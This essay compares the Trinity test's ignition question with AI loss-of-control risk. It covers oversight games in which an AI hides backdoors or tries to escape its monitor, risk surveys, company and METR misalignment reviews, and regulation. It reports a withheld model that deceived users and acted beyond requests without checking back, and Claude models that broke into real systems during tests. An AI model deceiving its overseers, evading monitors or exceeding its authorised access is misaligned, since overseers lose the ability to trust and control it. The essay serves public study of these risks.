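| Mafia | One player secretly eliminates the others, who try to work out who it is | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini hides a fault in a computer program, and the Guard looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor | 9.4% |

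To get these figures, Engels and colleagues had many models play one another and gave each a rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They used the Elo system from chess, in which

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two players' ratings. Equal players each win half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about one game in eleven. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. By extending the lines, they could estimate what would happen with a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability.

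They also allowed for supervision in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to supervise a stronger one still. Smaller gaps in strength are easier to manage, but every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of three stages has an 80 per cent chance of success, all three will succeed only about half the time. The percentages in the table assume the best number of stages for each game. The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would also be right half the time.

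PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent chance that highly advanced AI would pose a threat. That is close to the failure rate in three of the games, but the games cannot support such a figure for the real world, because the Houdinis were instructed to misbehave. The chance of losing control in this way is the chance that a system tries to escape multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries, and the games provide evidence only about the second. If one advanced system in ten tried to escape and nine in ten of those succeeded, the risk would be 9 per cent.

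Wargames is especially unlike a real escape. A third chatbot narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out. In 12 per cent of the games, the person the narrator had the AI try to manipulate was the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, a character from a chatbot website. Stronger Houdinis were no better at escaping than weaker ones, which suggests that the game was not measuring the ability that matters. The tests could also understate the danger. People would often have spotted the faults in Backdoor Code, and a real attacker could spread a fault across many files. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say that estimating the constant would require more realistic tests.

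Their other calculation is more useful, because it shows that a small risk can become a large one if people take it repeatedly. Suppose each new generation of AI carries the same chance p of a permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control after n generations is

(1 − p)^n

If each new generation of AI carries an independent 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one falls below one half after seven generations. If the risk is 1 per cent, this takes 69 generations. The physicists faced less of this cumulative risk because, after the Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, they had little reason to fear that another bomb of the same size would.

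### Estimates without a calculation

Most quoted probabilities of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements. The largest survey of them, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

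The median of 5 per cent is about 17,000 times Compton's supposed limit, but it should not be taken too literally. Another group was asked about the same disaster caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent, even though a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. The researchers gave these answers in late 2023, before they saw any of today's models.

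Forecasters disagree even more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38 per cent. Participants had months to argue with one another but hardly changed their estimates. Individual opinions range further still. Engels and colleagues mention three people who have spent years working on AI: Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is likely enough to be the default outcome; Amodei, whose estimate they give as 10 to 20 per cent; and Yann LeCun, who considers the chance negligible.

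The physicists of 1942 also disagreed at first, but they soon agreed that ignition was very unlikely, because Bethe could show Teller where he had gone wrong. Nobody in the AI debate has been able to settle the disagreement this way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, they pointed out, but an AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no theory from which to derive an answer.

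Critics are right that a 5 per cent estimate of the risk from AI should not go into a formula as though someone had measured it. But a government that ignores such estimates still has to decide what to do, and in doing so it will implicitly assume how large the risk is. The disagreement over the estimates is good evidence that nobody has shown the risk to be tiny.

### Risk reports

AI companies now publish long documents arguing that their models are safe enough. The main worry in these documents is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its August report, Anthropic breaks its case into numbered claims and grades them in words. It says its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a misalignment existed.

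A reader would have to guess what the words mean to compare this with Compton's limit. If "very unlikely" is one chance in fifty, and "somewhat likely" leaves two chances in five that the safeguards fail, the risk by this route could be as high as 0.8 per cent. Those numbers are invented, and Anthropic may have had much smaller ones in mind, but the words are too vague to show that the risk is below one in a thousand, let alone three in a million.

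Anthropic gives four arguments for "very unlikely", based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. These arguments are not fully independent, because experience with earlier models and tests of current ones both depend on people noticing misalignment when it is there. A kind of misalignment that people tend to miss could undermine both.

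METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed these reports since the first one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models could not do very much. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

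METR's next review of the misalignment case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, again mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They based this fairly brief review on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

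The argument that today's AI models are too limited to escape control resembles the best argument that the Trinity test was safe, which was that the bomb was far too small to ignite the air, however nitrogen reacted. But the physicists could calculate how far short the bomb fell. Nobody knows what abilities an AI system would need to escape control, so nobody can say how far short today's models fall.

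The margin is shrinking, whatever its size. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and found that the length of task models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Danger does not necessarily grow as fast as task length, but an argument that is good now may be poor a year later. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, because the best models now pass so many of the existing tests.

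METR has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. After the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

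Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means that the public, unlike METR, cannot see this evidence and has to trust METR's conclusions, much as Percy Bridgman had to trust the theorists in 1946.

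### The model that OpenAI held back

Tests can stop a release, as they did on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and would go beyond what users had asked it to do without checking back for instructions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI gave up a model that it had expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

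Nothing comparable happened in the Manhattan Project, where no test result on the ignition question ever delayed a bomb. OpenAI's decision shows that its tests can find serious faults and that the company will sometimes act on them to its own disadvantage, but not how many faults the tests miss. The model also already existed when OpenAI tested it. Stopping a release protects the public from a model that users might misuse or that might deceive them, but it would come too late for a model that could escape from the company's own computers. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

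### Should the builder have to prove it is safe?

If Compton would have stopped work on the bomb unless the risk of ending the world was minute, he put the burden of proof on its builders. Applied to AI, his rule means that nobody should build superintelligence until someone can show that the chance of losing control of it is low. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes the rule look like common sense. A taxi reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and the two relatives in the back seat. The passenger can refuse without proving that the jump will fail.

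The taxi comparison leaves out competition. If a rival is also building superintelligence, waiting may be dangerous too. Demanding proof that nobody knows how to supply is in practice a ban. Tegmark defended a ban in a debate with the policy writer Dean Ball on Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, where they also discussed what would happen if only one country adopted it. The Manhattan Project did not fully meet Compton's standard either, since it went ahead without the missing measurements.

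This is a good answer to anyone who wants a calculation for every new chatbot. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because having no way to show that something is safe is no reason to think it is safe. The danger from a rival could justify accepting some risk, but someone would still have to argue that the rival was the greater danger.

People who want to go ahead can take a different lesson from 1945, which is that fears about new technology may turn out to be groundless, as Teller's did. AI developers can also release a weak model, find out what goes wrong, correct it and then train a slightly stronger one. The physicists had no similar option, because they couldn't explode a small part of the Trinity bomb to see whether a little of the air would burn. More than a billion people use AI, and this has revealed many faults without a catastrophe. Delay would also postpone whatever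 good the next models could do.

The world survived the Trinity test, but that is weak evidence about other dangers, because nobody would be around to study a case in which the world ended. The physics is the good reason to think the air was never going to burn, and AI has no equivalent. Testing AI in steps is an advantage, but it works only if each model behaves much like the last and people can recover from a failed test.

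Some tests have already done harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

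People could recover from those incidents because the models were not capable enough to do lasting damage. So testing in steps relies on the same limited capabilities as METR's argument, and it will stop being safe at about the time that argument stops working.

### Who may accept the risk

In 1942 a few physicists decided how much risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable. The people building AI still largely decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, ran the tests and decided how to respond to the result.

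A company can also change its standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Rigid rules can go wrong when the tests are poor, but a company without them will decide how much risk is too much when it has a valuable new model ready to sell.

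Some of the people building AI want others to have a say. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July letter on pacing AI development, but no chief executive did, according to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026). Outside evaluation is one way to do that, and METR has already run a pilot assessment of AI agents inside four large companies (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, 2026).

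Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR cannot do the job. Some of its staff are friends with employees of AI companies, it shares a building with some of them, and it has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR's critical reviews are some evidence that its friendships have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a company can proceed even if METR calls its safety case inadequate.

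American states have begun to pass AI safety laws. California already requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers, a payments industry publication. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These duties would make it harder for a company to keep a danger to itself the way the physicists did in 1942, but they do not settle how large a risk a company may take with other people's lives.

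Amodei's November proposal would come closer to settling it. The proposal would require a waiting period and outside testing, and would give the government power to block risky training. That power matters more than the wait, because 60 or 90 days of testing will protect nobody if the evaluators find a problem and no one can extend the delay. Officials would still need a standard for deciding what to block, and without a calculation they would have to rely on much the same judgements as the companies now make.

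As with the bomb, even an elected government could accept the risk only on behalf of its own citizens. Losing control of an AI system in California could kill people in Kenya or Brazil, and none of these American laws or proposals gives them a vote.
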